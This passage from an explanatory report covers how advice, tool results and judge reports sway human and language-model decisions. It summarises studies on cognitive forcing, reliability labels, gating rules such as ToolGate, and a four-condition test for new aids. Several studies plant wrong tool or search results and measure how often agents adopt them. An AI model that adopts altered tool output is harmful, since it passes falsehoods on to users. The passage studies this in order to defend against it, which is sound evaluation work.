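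Accuracy also matters more than quantity when a language model acts on the warnings. In the repair loop that Kumar and colleagues studied, an uninformed judge's false reports led a model to damage its own work. Passing on only the most serious problem the judge reported cut the net loss from 10.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but the responses still ended up worse than they began. When a program listed which requirements each response had failed, the model revised 236 of 1,080 responses and broke only 13 requirements. The share of requirements met rose from 84% to 90%. A bare score from 1 to 5 helped less than telling the model to revise, probably because a score doesn't show what to fix.

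### Deciding before seeing the aid

A judge who commits to a verdict before seeing the aid can't let it replace their own examination of the case. Software can enforce this order by hiding the aid until the judge has recorded a verdict. An instruction to look at the case first, such as the one that came with R2 ImageChecker, doesn't ensure that judges follow it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this along with two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right suggestion on three quarters of the questions. On the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another.

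Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and compared possible replacements. Others saw the same material only after answering first, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers call these three designs *cognitive forcing*. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two.

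| Questions | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The explanations did little to protect people from wrong suggestions, even though a careful reader could have noticed that an ingredient was missing from the list. Forcing people to think recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy. It also seems to have made them slightly less likely to accept good suggestions, so overall accuracy barely changed. On these figures, forcing people to think would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five.

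The three designs did not differ significantly, so answering first was not clearly better than waiting or clicking a button. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw an algorithm's recommendation after making an initial decision themselves.

People tended to dislike the designs that protected them, although average ratings for trust and preference were only slightly lower with forcing than with immediate explanations, and those differences could be due to chance. They also found the forcing designs more complex. Participants who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. Forcing seemed to help people more if they enjoy effortful thinking. When the suggestion was wrong, their rate of finding the best overall replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

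Other ways of encouraging independent thought have mixed results. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* reports that, in flight simulations, people showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But accountability made dilution worse in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment. It may therefore help judges who check too little but hurt those who already try to use all the information available.

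For language-model judges, answering first is riskier, because those that get the answer wrong tend to penalise right ones.

### Telling the judge how reliable the aid is

If a judge knew when an aid was likely to be wrong, it could check those cases more carefully. One of the immediate-explanation designs in Buçinca's experiment showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low. People did no better with this display than with the explanation alone. They may not have known how to use the number, or may not have thought much about it.

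Yang and colleagues, who found that agents often adopt altered tool results, tested three instructions on six models. The first told the agent to compare results with what it knew and with the limits of the task. The second told it to check conflicting results by using tools again, and the third told it to report conflicts to the user. The table shows how often agents answered correctly when the tool was right and how often they adopted the tool's answer when it was wrong. With correct code results, accuracy stayed at about 100% throughout.

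| Instruction | Search right: correct | Search wrong: adopted | Sub-agent right: correct | Sub-agent wrong: adopted | Code wrong: adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 68.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% | 69.9% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts | 93.3% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Telling agents to compare results with their prior knowledge reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents doubt correct results. In search, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were right and prevented at most 7.8 points of errors when they were wrong. Even if every wrong answer it prevented became a right one, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only if searches were wrong more than about 30% of the time. Verifying is a safer default because it barely lowered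 accuracy when the tools were right.

Verification might work better outside the experiment, where further searches would not all return the same planted answer. Checking a doubtful result against an independent source should expose more errors than querying the same faulty tool again.

The researchers also attached labels to wrong search results and told the agents to take them into account. On average, agents adopted 74.9% of the results labelled as high reliability and 70.3% of those labelled as low. Numerical labels made even less difference. Agents adopted 71.5% of results labelled with a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% of those labelled 0.95. They also trusted results labelled as coming from Wikipedia about as much as those attributed to the social network X. Labels from a real provider would help only if the provider could tell which results were doubtful.

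A warning can have a larger effect when the agent has better evidence. Liu and colleagues showed an agent images of objects along with a false report that a detector had not found the object. The agent gave an average probability of 14% that the object was visible, compared with 99% after a true report. When the researchers instructed it to distrust tools that contradicted the image, the figure after a false report rose to 46%, while true reports had the same effect as before. The object was visible in every image, so much of the harm remained even with this warning.

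### Using the aid only on some cases

A developer can add a *gate*, a separate rule that decides when to use the aid, instead of asking the judge to discount bad advice. Wang and Vemuri tried this with the agent that copied a classifier's labels for research papers. For each paper, their gate checked the subjects of its neighbours, the papers it cited or that cited it. If enough neighbours shared a subject, the gate used the answer of an agent that could see their labels. Otherwise it kept the answer based on the classifier.

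| Papers, by share of neighbours with the same subject | Classifier's answer | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 29% | 18% |
| Some | 44% | 41% |
| Most | 71% | 83% |
| All papers | 48.1% | 47.5% |

The gate worked well on papers that resembled their neighbours, but it couldn't identify those papers. If most of a paper's neighbours are about machine learning, the gate detects agreement even when the paper itself is about something else. The gate seemed to raise overall accuracy by 7 points on the first of five runs, which the researchers had used to choose the threshold, but the gain disappeared when they averaged all five.

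A more flexible gate, trained on four signals including the classifier's confidence, did little better. A perfect chooser would have beaten the classifier-based agent by 17.5 points, but even the best rules Wang and Vemuri could find for those signals recovered only 2.7 to 5.6 of those points. On a second collection, of Wikipedia articles, the best rules recovered a smaller share of the gap, about 12% to 14%.

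A more sophisticated gate may not help. Suppose 100 cases look identical to the gate. The aid is right on 70 of them, the judge alone on 50, and both on 35. At least one of them is right on 85 cases, so a perfect chooser would get 85 right. But because the gate can't tell the cases apart, its best policy is to follow the aid every time, which gets 70 right. Getting the other 15 right as well would require a new signal that identifies the cases where the aid fails. The same limit applies to a judge that decides for itself when to trust the aid.

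Models sometimes fail to use information they already have. Altered code results, for example, leave traces in a model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues used these traces to push three models away from wrong results. All three adopted fewer wrong results, and Qwen3-30B gave more right answers, but the other two had no similar gain in accuracy. Pushing too hard made all three less accurate, even when the tool was right. Further training helped only slightly. The most consistent method rewarded models for preferring answers that resisted a wrong result. It reduced one model's adoption of wrong results in search by 4.7 points, but also lowered its accuracy with correct results by 1.7 points.

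A gate can also be designed to block useless tool calls rather than wrong ones. ToolGate, which Liu and colleagues built for agents that answer questions about images, is a simple statistical classifier that uses the conversation so far to allow or block the next tool call. It was trained on earlier calls, which counted as worth making only if they changed the agent's answer from wrong to right and the final answer was also right.

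With ToolGate, an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B made 1.02 calls per task instead of 2.73, used a third fewer tokens, and raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 72.5%. That gate was trained on the same kinds of questions it was tested on. A gate trained on other kinds of questions cut calls just as much but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. On a larger model, such a gate cut calls from 1.34 to 0.20 per task and left average accuracy unchanged, though accuracy fell by more than a point on each of two sets of high-resolution images. Skipping a call saves money but can deprive the agent of a detail it needs.

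When Liu and colleagues asked the agent itself to judge whether each call was worthwhile, it made more than twice as many calls as before, and its accuracy fell to 60%. Much of ToolGate's benefit came from taking into account which tool the agent was trying to use. A version that used only this information reached 72.1% accuracy with 1.34 calls per task. Developers might therefore get most of the benefit by recording how often each tool helps and restricting the ones that rarely do.

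### Shorter sources and required citations

A judge may need only part of a source document. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on 166 answers written from retrieved passages, giving it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source.

With the shortened source, the judge also raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, and so missed the target the researchers had set in advance. A judge may mistake a claim for an error when the sentence that supports it has been removed. When the researchers did the reverse and removed only the closest sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. Shortening the source in this way is therefore a good way to save money, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

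Requiring citations improved accuracy. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and told the judge to cite one for each error it reported, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while sensitivity fell by half a point. That small loss suggests that the rule rarely made the judge miss invented details, even though the source has no sentence to cite for them. The rule probably helps because the judge has to find something in the source before it reports an error.

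Both results come from a single run with one judge on one kind of task. On summaries, selecting the evidence for the judge in advance slightly lowered balanced accuracy, from 0.692 to 0.680. A team that wants to shorten its sources should therefore test the effect on its own material.

### A test for a new aid

To find out whether an aid helps a particular judge, a team can run the same cases under four conditions.

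| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No aid | How well the judge does alone |
| Correct aid | The most the aid can help |
| Wrong but plausible aid | How much harm the aid's errors do |
| Irrelevant aid of the same length | The effect of extra material with no useful content |

Kumar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two models that answered questions rather than judging answers. The irrelevant material was another question's background text, and the wrong material presented a plausible false answer as fact.

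| Correct answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No material | 31.6% | 44.6% |
| Correct material | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| Wrong material | 35.8% | 32.8% |
| Irrelevant material | 20.0% | 20.4% |

Irrelevant material did more damage than a plausible falsehood in both models. A test with only correct and wrong material would have missed this. A search tool that often returns irrelevant pages could therefore do serious harm even if nothing on those pages is false.

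The cases used to test a judge should include both sound and faulty items, so that the team can measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately. Some wrong aids should approve faulty work and others should condemn sound work, because judges often resist one kind of error better than the other.

The team should also count the errors the aid corrected and the errors it introduced, not only the difference. In one of Kumar's arithmetic repair tests, reports from a judge that could see the problems led a model to fix 23 solutions and break 29. The net loss of six looks like almost no effect, but the reports changed 52 outcomes. With separate counts, the team can look for what distinguishes the fixed solutions from the broken ones, and perhaps find a signal for a gate.

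The results also show how often the aid can be wrong before it stops being useful. If a correct aid raises accuracy by *G*, a wrong one lowers it by *L*, and the aid is wrong on a share *w* of cases, then:

**change in accuracy = (1 − w) × G − w × L**

An aid breaks even when *w* = *G* / (*G* + *L*), where *w* is the share of cases in which it is wrong, *G* is the accuracy gained when it is right, and *L* is the accuracy lost when it is wrong. In Buçinca's experiment, a correct suggestion with an immediate explanation raised accuracy by about 32 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 41. The AI could therefore be wrong up to about 44% of the time before people would do better without it. With cognitive forcing, the gain was about 27 points and the loss 22, which raises the limit to about 55%. These limits assume that people would respond the same way to a less reliable AI. If an aid is sometimes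 irrelevant, the formula needs a third term for those cases.

A language model's verdicts vary from run to run, so the team should run the unaided judge at least twice to see how many verdicts change by chance. People remember cases, so each person should see a given case in only one condition, with the conditions rotated across people. This comparison shows the aid's net effect but not which individual verdicts it changed. Asking each person for a verdict before and after seeing the aid shows which ones changed, but it also makes people examine the case before they see the aid. This hides any harm the aid would have done by leading them to look less carefully.

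Planted errors can also exaggerate the danger, because agents seem to follow a tool's ordinary mistakes less often. Teams should therefore collect the aid's real errors where they can and estimate *w* from its record on their own cases.
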